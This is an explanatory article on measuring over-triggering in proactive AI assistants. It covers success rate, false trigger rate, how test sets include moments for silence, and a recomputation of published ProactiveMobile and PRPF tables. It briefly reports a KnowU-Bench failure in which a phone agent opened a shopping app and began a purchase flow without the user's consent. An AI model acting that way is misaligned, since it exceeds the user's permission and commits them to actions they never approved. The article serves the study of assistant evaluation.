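# Measuring over-triggering in proactive AI assistants: success rate and false trigger rate

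## What a proactive assistant decides, and the ways it can be wrong

A proactive assistant is an AI system that decides for itself when to act or offer help, based on what it observes of the user. The more familiar reactive assistant waits for a request and then carries it out, so the user has to notice a need, put it into words and decide when to ask. A proactive assistant takes over that work, but it can also offer help when the user wants none, a mistake that a reactive assistant rarely makes. The usual name for this mistake is over-triggering. Evaluators therefore measure both the success rate, which is how often the assistant does the right thing, and the false trigger rate, which is how often it acts when it should have stayed silent.

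*ProactiveMobile*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) from the phone maker Xiaomi (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference between reactive and proactive assistants with an air conditioner. It is over 35 °C outside. A phone's owner has complained about the heat on social media, and the navigation system shows that they are nearly home. The phone's profile of the owner shows that in hot weather they like the air conditioner at 23 °C with the fan on level 2. With a reactive assistant, the owner has to specify everything, including the temperature and fan speed. The proactive assistant asks whether to switch the air conditioner on in advance, and when the owner says yes, the assistant starts it with those settings.

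Kong and colleagues sort the clues in such a case into four kinds: the user's profile, the state of the device (location, battery, notifications), the state of the world (weather, time of day, public holidays) and the user's recent behaviour, which the model receives as a written log or a series of screenshots. No single clue is enough to decide whether the user needs help. The weather is the same for everyone in the city, and the habit holds all summer, so it shows only a general preference. Only the navigation reading suggests that the user needs help at this particular minute, and even that can mislead if the user is stopping at home just long enough to collect a suitcase.

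Proactive assistants reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list or suggest a menu for a dinner party. Three weeks later, OpenAI introduced Dots, which *Introducing dots* called "always-on agents". By December, OpenAI had extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots can catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. They can also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

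In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) reported that Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch. Siegler thinks unprompted nudges will keep people using these services, because many users try one idea and then don't know what else to ask for. He also expects people to turn the service off if it nudges them too often. If he is right about both, makers have commercial reasons to increase interventions and to limit them, so they need to measure whether their assistant intervenes too often or too rarely.

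### When to act, and what to do

To make the air-conditioner offer, the assistant has to decide whether to speak up now and what to offer. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and points out that a response may be "correct but mistimed". An assistant can easily get one decision right and the other wrong. If it offers to cool the flat at noon, when the owner has five more hours at the office, the content is right but the timing is wrong. If it offers to play music as the owner pulls into the drive, sweating, the timing may be right but the content wrong.

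When a proactive assistant chooses what to do, it also chooses how far to go. Kaur and colleagues list several degrees, ranging from staying passive to acting outright, with clarifying questions, recommendations and warnings in between. They want designers to separate low-risk suggestions from steps that commit the user to something. Muse, for instance, checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Asking first limits the damage a bad decision can do, but it does less about over-triggering, because the request still interrupts a user who wanted nothing and now has to read it and say no.

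Tests usually score timing at decision moments, points at which the assistant must either act or stay silent. In *ProactiveMobile*, the model receives the four kinds of information at one such moment and returns one answer, consisting of a stated intention and a list of commands chosen from 63 functions. An empty list means silence, either because the model found no intention worth acting on or because none of the functions can carry out the one it found. When action is right, a moment can have up to three accepted answers, because a person going home in the heat, for example, might welcome more than one kind of help.

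So the assistant makes both decisions in one output, and it decides when to make an offer by answering yes or no at each moment. If it makes an offer five hours early, it has wrongly answered yes at that moment.

The idea of weighing help against interruption long predates these systems. It is usually traced to a 1999 conference paper by Eric Horvitz, *Principles of mixed-initiative user interfaces*, which set out principles for software in which either the person or the program may make the next move ("mixed initiative"). Kaur and colleagues cite it among the foundational works of their field. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's survey of intervention timing, follows a line of research on interruptibility from the same year to 2017. In An's account, those researchers worked out the cost of an interruption rigorously, but their software could do little that was worth interrupting anyone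 for. The assistants of 2024 to 2026 can do a great deal, but their makers have rediscovered that cost only in parts, such as a penalty for false alarms, mental load, social offence or computing expense. An finds that the two groups have hardly cited each other, and builds the survey on one rule meant to cover both, that an assistant should step in only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting.

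### Five outcomes

Comparing what the user wanted at a decision moment with what the assistant did gives five possible results. Three of them occur when the user wants help. In a right action, the assistant's output matches an accepted answer, such as offering to turn on the air conditioner when the user is ten minutes from a hot flat. In a wrong action, the assistant acts at a good time but offers the wrong thing, such as ordering a takeaway the user doesn't want or running the air conditioner in heating mode. In a missed need, the assistant stays silent and the user comes home to a hot flat.

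The other two outcomes occur at no-action moments, which the test labels as times when the assistant should stay silent. Staying silent counts as a correct silence, and anything else is a false trigger, whatever its quality. If the owner is driving past the house on the way to the airport, a flawless offer to set the air conditioner to 23 °C is as much a false trigger as a garbled one. Pulse, a 2025 forerunner of Dots, gave users suggestions without waiting for a question. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI warned that some suggestions would miss the mark and that a user might get tips for a project they had already completed, which would probably be a false trigger.

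The five outcomes are hard for users to tell apart. The phone does nothing in both a missed need and a correct silence, and it shows a useless message in both a wrong action and a false trigger. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a log of dismissed suggestions whether the assistant misjudged the moment or only the content, and the log doesn't include missed needs. To distinguish the outcomes, someone has to record whether the user wanted help at each moment.

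An compares everyday assistants with health apps on phones, where researchers randomise the moments at which the app steps in and then measure the effect on a validated short-term outcome. Everyday assistance has no such outcome. For example, there is no agreed way to measure, an hour later, whether the user welcomed a dinner-party menu. Testers instead rely on labels, which are judgements about what a user in that situation would have wanted, so any errors in those judgements affect every figure for over-triggering.

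### Precision, recall and the base rate

Two ratios summarize the five outcomes. Precision is the share of the assistant's suggestions that the user wanted, and recall is the share of the user's needs that the assistant met. An assistant can usually improve one by giving up some of the other. If it speaks only when the case is overwhelming, nearly all its suggestions will be welcome but most needs will go unmet, whereas if it speaks constantly, it will meet more needs but most of its suggestions will be unwanted.

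A third quantity, the base rate of need, is the share of all decision moments at which the user wants help. It depends on the user or the test set, not the assistant, but it has a large effect on how good the assistant looks. The table below shows a hypothetical assistant in two runs of 1,000 decision moments, behaving the same way in both. When the user wants help, the assistant does the right thing 60% of the time, the wrong thing 20% and nothing 20%. When the user doesn't want help, it speaks up 10% of the time.

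| Outcome | User wants help at 500 of 1,000 moments | User wants help at 50 of 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong action | 100 | 10 |
| Missed need | 100 | 10 |
| False trigger | 50 | 95 |
| Correct silence | 450 | 855 |
| **Precision** | 300 of 450 suggestions (67%) | 30 of 135 suggestions (22%) |
| **Recall** | 300 of 500 needs (60%) | 30 of 50 needs (60%) |

Recall doesn't change, because it depends only on the moments when the user wants help. Precision falls from 67% to 22%, even though the assistant behaves the same way, because there are more moments when it can trigger falsely. The 95 false triggers now outnumber the 30 right actions by about three to one. Precision measured in a test where half the moments call for help is therefore a poor guide to precision on a phone whose owner wants help at one moment in twenty.

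These figures count a wrong action as both an unwanted suggestion and an unmet need. An evaluator interested only in timing could reasonably count it as a success, because the assistant spoke at a good moment. Precision then becomes 89% in the first column and 30% in the second, and recall rises to 80% in both. Either counting rule is reasonable, but readers can hardly interpret a figure without knowing which one it uses.

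If a tester collects only moments at which the user wants help, the base rate is 100%. This is a natural way to build a test, because it is easy to think of situations in which someone needs help, and a situation in which no one does hardly seems worth testing. Over 1,000 such moments, the imaginary assistant would take 600 right actions, take 200 wrong ones and miss 200 needs. The rows for false triggers and correct silences would be empty, because both require a no-action moment. Its precision would be a respectable 75%, and all the wrong actions would be errors of content. Changing the assistant to speak up at every no-action moment in real life, instead of one in ten, would not change its score on this test.

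A developer who tunes a model against a test like that will also gradually train it not to stay silent when it should. Silence is always an error on the test, so any change that makes the assistant speak more often will either raise the success rate or leave it unchanged. Kaur and colleagues worry more generally that accuracy, relevance and task completion all don't measure whether an agent stepped in at the right time.

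Kong and colleagues found this problem in a model they trained to answer in several formats. When the model produced only commands, with no recommendation to the user, it acted at 100% of the no-action moments, yet its success rate was 8.44%. When it reasoned first, then wrote a recommendation, then gave the commands, it acted at only 2.21% of those moments, but its success rate was 7.38%. Success rate alone therefore ranks the version that always acts above the one that rarely acts when it shouldn't. The fault was visible because *ProactiveMobile* includes moments whose correct answer is an empty list. Removing those moments could not have lowered the commands-only version's success rate, and would have removed the only evidence against it.

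## Building a test set that includes moments for silence

No-action moments are hard to collect, because someone has to look at the user's situation, think of what an assistant might offer, and decide that none of it is worth an interruption. Depending on the benchmark, that decision comes from outside reviewers, the users themselves, or a rule built into the test.

### Outside reviewers: ProactiveMobile

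Kong and colleagues built *ProactiveMobile* largely with language models, then had people check the result. Each item starts from a trace of phone use. Half of the items contain screenshots from three public collections and one of the team's own, with about eight screenshots per item in the test set. The other half contain written logs of taps and swipes, which Claude Sonnet 4 generated from phone commands. For each trace, one of three models, picked at random, wrote the rest of the context. The team discarded and regenerated any context that another model, o1, rated implausible.

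The users are invented, so nobody can ask them whether they wanted help. The method also tends to produce situations where the user needs help, because the team typically gave a model a phone instruction, such as reminding the user to charge the battery, and asked for a situation that leads naturally to it. Silence becomes a possible answer only in the later steps.

Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then read each context and together proposed 30 candidates for what the phone should do next. They were told to recommend something if the need was explicit and urgent, and to answer "no recommendation" if it was ambiguous or could wait. Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped the candidates by meaning and kept the three groups with the most support, so a moment can have up to three accepted answers.

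"Explicit and urgent" is a strict standard. When Dots offers to claim back $300 on a television, the user has shown no interest in a refund, and the matter isn't urgent until the shop's deadline approaches. Many people would still like to hear about it. A stricter rule for what counts as a need results in a test with more no-action moments and more welcome offers counted as false triggers.

Next, Gemini 2.5 Pro padded the context with roughly five to twenty times as much irrelevant text as relevant text. In one published item, a photographer in Sydney has goods in an Amazon basket and is looking up the exchange rate between US and Australian dollars. The context also includes the user's search for the capital of China and the European Space Agency's preparations for a Mars programme. Padding makes no-action moments harder to judge, because a model may mistake an added detail for a need. It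 could also make some labels wrong, because the team generated the candidate intentions before adding the padding. If an added detail creates a need, only the later review can catch it.

Claude Sonnet 4 then translated the intentions into commands from the pool of 63 functions. An empty list can also mean that no function fits the need, so the test records a false trigger when an assistant offers help the phone can't deliver, even if it read the user correctly. These labels depend on the function pool. Kong and colleagues merged overlapping functions and removed those the benchmark didn't use, so the data they released in July 2026 has 61 functions. It also has 3,658 test items instead of 3,660. Merging duplicates shouldn't change a label, but adding a function could turn a correct silence into a missed need.

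The review had three stages. Automatic rules removed malformed items, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rest for consistency, and 30 trained annotators made the final decision. Three annotators labelled each item independently, and the team kept it if at least two agreed. The cleaning took four months and cost $210,000.

When checking items, Gemini had to reject any in which the recommendation would disrupt what the user was doing, or in which the user could do the same thing in one or two taps. It also had to reject no-action items whose user was a caricature, such as an aimless person with no fixed hobbies and irregular meals. With enough caricatures in the test, a model could learn to recognise the moments for silence from the writing style alone.

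A two-of-three vote leaves some labels in doubt, because an item on which one annotator disagreed counts as much as a unanimous one. The photographer's case is debatable. The accepted answer is an offer to open Wise, a money-transfer app that the user already prefers for its low fees, to check the rate and pay. GPT-5 and o1 both recommended nothing, which the test counts as missed needs. But the user is already checking the rate, knows about Wise, and has shown no sign of hurry. A reviewer who applied the "explicit and urgent" rule could reasonably have chosen silence.

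The finished test set has 1,832 screenshot items and 1,828 text items. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Xiaomi team, proposes a small model that decides whether to act before a larger one works out what to do. It counts 1,250 no-action moments in the test set and 2,410 that call for a recommendation, so silence is right for 34% of the items. The false trigger rates it gives for each type of item imply that nearly half of the text items call for silence, but fewer than a quarter of the screenshot items do.

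### "Reject all": ProactiveBench

An older benchmark, ProactiveBench, took its test situations from real computer use. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded keyboard and mouse input, web pages and applications, and used a language model to turn the recordings into short descriptions of events. They then had nine language models propose tasks for each event and kept the five proposals closest in meaning to one another. Three annotators marked each proposal "accept", "reject" or "reject all". "Reject" meant that the proposal was poor, while "reject all" meant that nothing in the events implied any task the user might want done. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and obtained 1,760 labelled entries.

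"Reject all" is thus the no-action label, and recordings of real work contain many moments that could receive it. In one published sequence, a user opens a browser tab, switches to a code editor three seconds later, and has still typed nothing four seconds after that. In those seven seconds or so, the model offered to review the user's search history, then to open a terminal, then to find coding tutorials. All three offers were rejected. *ProactiveMobile* probably has fewer such idle moments, because its traces come from people or models carrying out phone commands.

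Showing annotators actual proposals makes the judgement concrete, but it also lets the proposals influence the label. An annotator can label an idle moment as one where the user needed help because a single proposal was attractive, or may decide that there was nothing to be done because all five were weak. Lu and colleagues kept the five proposals that were most alike, so a good but unusual one could have been discarded before any annotator saw it.

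Lu and colleagues used the annotators' labels to train a "reward model", which imitates the annotators' judgements and scores assistants in their place on 233 recorded events. They checked it against the human majority on 120 entries held out of its training. Judging by the published percentages, there were 30 entries for each combination of the user needing or not needing help and the assistant speaking or staying silent. The reward model matched the annotators on all 60 entries where the assistant had made a suggestion. All ten of its errors were on entries where the assistant had stayed silent. It marked six missed needs as correct and four correct silences as wrong.

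Without that training, the judge would have been far worse. Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o in the same role, and it accepted all 30 suggestions that the annotators had considered unnecessary. With GPT-4o as the judge, ProactiveBench could have detected almost no over-triggering. A test can contain carefully labelled no-action moments and still fail to measure false triggers if the scoring model accepts every offer.

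### Silence as whatever remains

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that monitors the wearer's surroundings and offers help such as bus times and price comparisons. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of ordinary life with glasses or a chest-mounted camera. They then watched the recordings, marked the periods when they would have welcomed help, and described the help they wanted. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average. The assistant should stay silent the rest of the time, and any suggestion it makes then counts as a "false detection".

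The volunteers knew their own preferences and habits, which no outside reviewer could know. One volunteer wanted price comparisons for electronics but not for cheap everyday goods, so comparing prices on a cheap item was a false trigger for that person. Showing bus times at a stop the wearer rarely used was also a false trigger.

But a person may leave a moment unmarked without having rejected help. Someone reviewing hours of video marks the needs that come to mind, and some kinds of help don't come to mind until an assistant offers them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reminder to get up after sitting too long, which a participant may not mark as a need but may find reasonable on seeing it. They don't count how often this happened, so we can't tell how many of ProAgent's false detections were really labeling errors. In a later survey of the same 20 people, 75% said the assistant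 wasn't intrusive and the rest were neutral. This is consistent with some of the false detections being tolerable, but participants rated the assistance as a whole, not each disputed suggestion.

Test builders can also construct no-action moments that no one has to judge individually. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, Chen and Wang (2026) study assistants that bring up things the user said weeks or months ago. They take a question from a collection of long chat histories and fill the assistant's memory only with messages from conversations that contain no evidence for the answer. The assistant then has nothing relevant to recall, so any memory it brings up is a false alarm.

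This rule can be wrong too, because a message may be useful without containing the answer. Chen and Wang therefore had one person and two language models label 240 of the false alarms. Most were judged unhelpful. Among those labelled after the team fixed a translation problem, 3% to 12% were useful near misses by majority vote. The two language models could outvote the person, so these percentages partly reflect what the models label as useful.

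Errors on this scale matter only for close comparisons. Suppose an assistant makes 200 false triggers at 1,000 no-action moments, a rate of 20%. Reclassifying 3% to 12% of those triggers as responses to real needs would lower the rate to between 19.5% and 18.0%. The assistant would still be a nuisance, but it might no longer rank behind a rival whose rate was half a point lower. The 3% to 12% range probably doesn't apply to phones or glasses. Reasonable people will disagree more often about whether a shopper wants to hear about cheaper headphones than about whether an old message helps to answer a question, which is a narrower judgment.

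### Tests that never call for silence

Some tests measure only whether an assistant notices needs the user hasn't stated. They are good at finding missed needs, which users seldom notice or report. Chen and Wang cite a study, MemUse, in which a system could answer 79% of direct questions about its memories but used only 8% of the relevant facts in conversation. Its users would have had little reason to suspect that it could recall so much more.

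A figure like that 8% can rank assistants by how much they notice, but it doesn't show whether a system tuned to speak up more would bring up more of the relevant facts or just everything it remembers. An easy way to check any benchmark for this weakness is to calculate the score of an imaginary assistant that makes an offer at every moment. If the unneeded offers don't lower its score, the benchmark has no effective penalty for false triggers.

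A test builder could add moments for silence with fairly little work by borrowing Chen and Wang's idea and removing whatever creates the need. In the air-conditioner example, this could mean deleting the navigation reading that shows the owner is nearly home. Someone would have to check the edited item, because the remaining clues might still justify an offer.

### Choices for the test builder

In real use, moments that call for silence far outnumber moments when the user needs help, so a test set with the same proportions would have too few moments of need to score. A builder who reports a separate rate for each kind of moment can instead include enough of both to make both rates precise. With 1,250 moments that call for silence, a false trigger rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. With 100, the margin would be about 6 points.

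False trigger rates measured on small subsets can be misleading. *ProactiveMobile* includes 64 items from two scenarios, deliveries and smart homes, that don't appear in the training data. Kong and colleagues report a false trigger rate of 3.57% for o1 on these items, which looks like one false trigger in 28, so one more would have doubled the rate.

The share of no-action items also matters in training data, because a model trained on few examples where silence is the right answer is unlikely to learn to stay silent. Ding and colleagues had fewer no-action items than other items when they trained their small model, so they repeated the no-action items until the two groups were equal in size.

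The difficulty of the no-action moments affects the result at least as much as their number. A phone lying untouched at three in the morning is an easy case, and almost any assistant would have a low false trigger rate on a test full of such cases. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, includes a harder case. The agent is monitoring a shopping situation, but the user has no relevant routine and hasn't agreed to any purchase, so the agent should simply keep watching. In a published failure, the agent opened a shopping app and started a shopping flow without asking. The case is hard because the shopping context seems to call for action, but the label is fairly easy to defend because it depends on whether a routine or the user's consent exists, not on a reviewer's taste.

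Chen and Wang's results show how much a false trigger rate can depend on the difficulty of the test. Their simplest assistant compares the current message with every stored memory and speaks if the best match exceeds a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that it gave false alarms 5% of the time with 8 irrelevant memories in store. With 2,048, the same threshold gave false alarms 84% to 100% of the time, although silence was still the right answer. Simple probability explains most of this increase. If each irrelevant memory has the same small, independent chance *p* of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of *N* memories does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A 5% rate at *N* = 8 implies that *p* is about 0.64%, which makes a false alarm practically certain at *N* = 2,048. Results from a benchmark with short, tidy contexts may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant will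 behave on a phone that holds years of messages, which is a good reason to pad the contexts as Kong and colleagues did.

Annotators often disagree about hard cases, the moments when an assistant is likely to interrupt unnecessarily. A test set made only of hard cases would therefore have less reliable labels, and it would exaggerate how often an assistant interrupts on an ordinary day. Publishing separate rates for easy and hard cases, along with the annotators' votes, would show whether an assistant's false triggers occur mostly where annotators disagreed.

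The builder also has to decide whose wishes the label represents. A single label for everyone is easy to reuse and lets different teams compare models on the same items, but it counts differences of taste as errors. In ProAgent's user study, some participants valued price comparisons for expensive products, while others found them promotional or preferred to check prices themselves. Personal labels solve this problem, but the builder has to collect them from each user. Yang and colleagues needed 20 people to review 92 hours of their own recordings.

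A compromise is to write the preference into the context. If the user's profile includes a preference for price comparisons only on expensive goods, an outside reviewer can label a cheap purchase as a moment for silence, and an assistant has a fair chance of getting it right. ProAgent does something similar during use. When a wearer says they don't want bus times at a particular stop, it stores that preference with the location, and preferences learned this way reduced its false detections by 5.8%. The compromise works only for preferences that someone has thought to state, and the user might not have known whether they wanted the reminder to stand up until the assistant offered it.

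## Computing success rate and false trigger rate

Once every decision moment has a label, scoring an assistant takes two divisions. Kong and colleagues define them for *ProactiveMobile* in this way:

SR = (moments at which the output matches an accepted answer) ÷ (all moments in the test)

FTR = (no-action moments at which the assistant acted) ÷ (all no-action moments)

SR covers every moment in the test, while FTR covers only the moments when the user doesn't want help. If the assistant offers the wrong thing to someone who wanted help, its SR falls but its FTR stays the same.

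### Deciding what matches

Counting false triggers is easy, because a program only has to check whether the list of commands is empty. SR is harder to compute, because two different lists of commands can do the same job. Kong and colleagues therefore use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare the output with each accepted answer. The moment counts as a success if the output is functionally equivalent to any of them, and as a failure otherwise.

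In the example of the photographer with goods in an Amazon basket, the accepted answer calls a banking function and specifies the bank (Wise), the service (foreign exchange) and the task (check the exchange rate). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Kong and colleagues had trained on the benchmark called the same function with the same bank and service, but it left out the task and gave the location as "global". This is a match on a looser measure that compares only the names of the functions, in order. For SR, the judge has to decide whether opening Wise's exchange service is the same as checking the rate there. Because SR is stricter, OpenAI's o1 has an SR of only 17.02%, although it gets the function names right on 54.18% of items.

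Kong and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts 98% of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge about 73 of 3,660 items. If every error went in the same direction, SR would be off by two points. Errors probably go in both directions and partly cancel, but a gap of about one point between two models is still weak evidence of a real difference.

### A hundred moments

Suppose a test has 100 moments, 40 at which the user needs help and 60 that call for silence. An assistant produces these results:

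| | User needs help (40) | Silence is right (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 14 | – |
| Wrong action | 10 | – |
| Silence | 16 missed needs | 51 correct silences |
| False trigger | – | 9 |

FTR is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. The 10 wrong actions don't enter into it.

The assistant's SR for this day depends on what counts as a success and which moments are included. If a correct silence counts, there are 14 + 51 = 65 successes in 100 moments, and SR is 65%. If only right actions count, SR is 14%. An evaluator could also divide the right actions by the 40 moments of need, which gives an SR of 35%.

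### Whether correct silence counts

Read literally, the definition of SR in *ProactiveMobile* counts correct silence as a success. The accepted answer at a no-action moment is an empty list, so an empty output matches it. This rule is sensible because staying silent at the right time is part of the assistant's job, but it also rewards an assistant that does nothing. Ding and colleagues count 1,250 no-action moments in the test set, so an assistant that never acts would have an SR of 1,250 ÷ 3,660, or 34.2%, and a perfect FTR of zero.

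If correct silence doesn't count as success, the always-silent assistant scores zero, as most people would probably want. But a perfect assistant would then have an SR of only 65.8%, because it would succeed at the 2,410 moments of need and get no credit for the rest. A reader who didn't know this would think the perfect assistant fails a third of the time.

Counting silence also makes the two rates overlap. If the assistant in the example learned to suppress all nine false triggers and changed in no other way, its SR would rise from 65% to 74%, although it would be no better at helping anyone. A reader can undo this overlap. Let *q* be the share of moments that call for silence, and *h* the share of needs that the assistant meets with a right action. Then

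SR = *q* × (1 − FTR) + (1 − *q*) × *h*

In the example, silence contributes 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, or 51 points. The other 14 points come from the 40 moments of need, so *h* is 14/40 = 35%.

The same formula can show which rule a published table used. If every correct silence counts as a success, SR must be at least *q* × (1 − FTR), because correct silences alone contribute that much. A lower figure rules out this rule. If no silence counts, SR can't be higher than 1 − *q*, so a figure above that limit means the table counted at least some silences.

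### Outputs that a program can't read

Language models sometimes return broken output, such as a command list with a missing bracket or reasoning with no commands after it. Suppose this happened at 10 of the 100 moments, 4 of them among the 16 missed needs and 6 among the 51 correct silences. The evaluator can treat these outputs as silence, leave them out, or count them as errors in both rates.

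| Treatment of the 10 unreadable outputs | SR, silence counts | SR, only right actions count | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As silence | 65 ÷ 100 = 65% | 14 ÷ 100 = 14% | 9 ÷ 60 = 15% |
| Left out | 59 ÷ 90 = 66% | 14 ÷ 90 = 16% | 9 ÷ 54 = 17% |
| As errors | 59 ÷ 100 = 59% | 14 ÷ 100 = 14% | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% |

Counting an unreadable output as no action is usually the most realistic treatment for the user, since a phone that can't read a command does nothing. But it gives the model credit for judgement it may not have had. A reasonable compromise is to count the output as a failure in SR, keep the moment in the denominator of FTR without counting it as a false trigger, and report the number of unreadable outputs. Excluding these outputs is the hardest option to defend, because each model is then scored on a slightly different set of moments.

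### Checking the published tables

Neither Kong and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues state whether correct silence counts towards the SR in their tables. The data card that Kong and colleagues released with the benchmark gives no scoring rule for silence or unreadable outputs. Much of the answer can be calculated from the published figures, though neither paper includes the calculation that follows.

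The share of no-action moments in each half of the test can be calculated from o1's false trigger r ​​rates (FTR). Kong and colleagues report an FTR of 6.56% on the text items, 29.45% on the screenshot items and 14.09% overall. The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of no-action moments in each half, so the text items must account for (29.45 − 14.09) ÷ (29.45 − 6.56), or 67%, of the 1,250 no-action moments. That is about 839 of the 1,828 text items (46%), which leaves about 411 of the 1,832 screenshot items (22%).

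On the 259 easiest text items, o1 has an FTR of 2.73% and the trained Qwen model has an FTR of 6.82%. If both models were tested on the same no-action moments, there must be 220 of them, with 6 false triggers for o1 and 15 for the trained model. Only the other 39 items would then call for help.

The table compares the two limits with the published success rate (SR). PRPF, a system by Ding and colleagues, puts a small model in front of a larger one to decide whether to act.

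| Results | FTR | Lowest possible SR if every correct silence counts | Highest possible SR if none counts | Published SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, text (Kong and colleagues) | 6.56% | 43% | 54% | 21.55% |
| Trained Qwen, text (Kong and colleagues) | 8.51% | 42% | 54% | 26.04% |
| o1, easiest text (Kong and colleagues) | 2.73% | 83% | 15% | 30.50% |
| Trained Qwen, easiest text (Kong and colleagues) | 6.82% | 79% | 15% | 37.07% |
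| PRPF, text (Ding and colleagues) | 1.75% | 45% | 54% | 65.15% |
| PRPF, screenshots (Ding and colleagues) | 17.99% | 18% | 78% | 17.19% |

In Kong and colleagues' SR, some correct silences seem to have counted as successes and others as failures. On text as a whole, o1 was correctly silent at about 43% of all moments, but its SR is half that, so not every correct silence can have counted as a success. Some must have, because only 39 easy text items called for help. Correct actions alone could therefore give an SR of at most 15% on easy text, and both models scored at least twice that.

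One possible cause is that the judge, a language model, handles two empty lists inconsistently. It might sometimes label them functionally equivalent and sometimes respond that there is nothing to compare. This is a guess, and such inconsistency would be surprising given the judge's 98% agreement with experts, unless the agreement check included few silences. Kong and colleagues say their code is public, so anyone could test the guess by submitting an empty answer for every no-action moment and counting the successes.

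PRPF's SR on text, by contrast, is 65.15%, which is above the 54% that an assistant could reach with right actions alone, so part of it must come from silence. This can also be shown without estimating the no-action share. Ding and colleagues report that the small model silenced 1,235 of the 1,828 text items and passed only 593, or 32%, to the model that can act. Even if all 593 had ended in a perfect action, more than 32 points of the SR would still have to come from silence. In fact, only about a third of the 593 outputs had the right function names. Ding and colleagues attribute most of the system's high name accuracy on text to a "silence dividend", but they don't extend the point to SR.

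The results for TongUI-7B, a small open model built to operate screens, show that correct silences count as matches on both text and screenshots. Its false trigger rates are consistent with 34 false triggers at 183 no-action moments on text and 6 at 38 on screenshots. That leaves 149 correct silences on text and 32 on screenshots, or 8.15% and 1.75% of the items in each half. These percentages equal its published scores for getting the function names right, so all its matches must have been silences. PRPF's screenshot score in the same table suggests that silence doesn't count there, because 17.19% is below the 18% it would have earned from silence, but that difference is too small to rely on.

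TongUI's SR on text is 8.04%, or 147 items, so nearly all of its 149 silences counted as successes. Its SR on screenshots is 0.33%, or 6 items, so at least 26 of its 32 silences did not. The SR in Ding and colleagues' paper therefore appears to include correct silences on the text half of the test but exclude most of them on the screenshot half.

### How much of PRPF's gain is scoring

Ding and colleagues report that PRPF raises SR from 20.82% to 41.15%. The lower figure is for Kong and colleagues' trained Qwen model. Its row matches the original paper in every figure, so Ding and colleagues appear to have copied the row rather than rescored the model. If so, they are comparing a text score that leaves out many correct silences with one that includes them. SR rises only from 15.61% to 17.19% on screenshots, but from 26.04% to 65.15% on text, which accounts for about 19.5 of the 20.3 points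 of overall gain.

A better gate could not produce an increase that large on text. The trained Qwen model was already silent at more than 90% of the no-action moments in the text items, so suppressing every remaining false trigger would have corrected about 4% of all text items.

Under the newer rule, the older model's correct silences alone would have given it a text SR of about 42%. A plausible upper limit is its name accuracy on text, 56.84%, because every model in Ding and colleagues' text results has a lower SR than name accuracy. Combining this range with the unchanged screenshot results gives an estimated overall SR between 29% and 36%. PRPF would still be ahead, but by 5 to 12 points instead of 20.

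Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Ding and colleagues also trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same benchmark data without the gate, and scored it themselves. It reached 34.56%, 6.59 points below PRPF. Name accuracy, which does credit silence in both halves, is 9.75 points higher for PRPF than for the older model. The gate probably does help, but roughly 8 to 15 of the 20 points seem to come from the scoring.

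### Denominators that change with the model

The denominator of FTR, the number of no-action moments, differs between models in both papers. It should be the same for every model because it is a property of the test. FTR otherwise looks safer than SR, because it involves neither a judge nor a decision about silence.

Unreadable outputs appear to be one reason. TongUI's overall FTR is 18.10%, lower than the 23.84% of OpenAI's far stronger GPT-5.5. But TongUI's published rates are consistent with 40 false triggers at only 221 no-action moments, and the test has 1,250. The scoring probably left out the other thousand or so because the model's output was unreadable. Counting those outputs as silence would put TongUI's FTR at about 3%, while counting them as false triggers would put it at about 86%.

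Kong and colleagues' results on the 64 items about deliveries and smart homes have similar gaps, this time in SR. GPT-5's SR of 14.55% can't come from a whole number of successes out of 64. It fits 8 out of 55, which means nine outputs are missing. Eight successes out of all 64 items would give an SR of 12.5%.

The other reason is that some items appear to accept both silence and an action. The released data stores a separate command list for each accepted answer, so an item can have both an empty list and a non-empty one. Ding and colleagues' figures suggest that this happens often. Their error analysis lists 124 false triggers for PRPF, which is 7.21% of about 1,720 moments, not 1,250. Items that accept both answers would also explain why one table shows the small model silencing 239 items that called for a recommendation, while the error analysis counts only 200. Silence would also have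 been acceptable for the other 39.

If so, the scoring picks the accepted answer closest to the output and then classifies the moment by that answer. When an assistant stays silent at such an item, the item counts as a correctly handled no-action moment. When the assistant acts, the item usually counts as a moment of need and is excluded from FTR. A quiet assistant thus gets a larger denominator as well as fewer false triggers. With the fixed denominator in the formula, PRPF's 124 false triggers would give an FTR of 9.9% instead of 7.21%.

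This would also raise the score of an assistant that never makes a suggestion. Silence would be acceptable at at least 1,720 of the 3,660 moments, so an always-silent assistant would score 47.0% or more on any measure that credits silence. On name accuracy, PRPF scores 55.00% and the trained Qwen model scores 45.25%, so the always-silent assistant would beat the trained model.

None of this changes the earlier findings about SR. If more items accept silence, the lower limit in the table rises, so Kong and colleagues' text figures are even further from including every silence. The upper limit doesn't fall, because an assistant can still succeed at those items by acting. PRPF's text SR must still include silence, because the small model passed on only 593 text items, too few to account for that SR.

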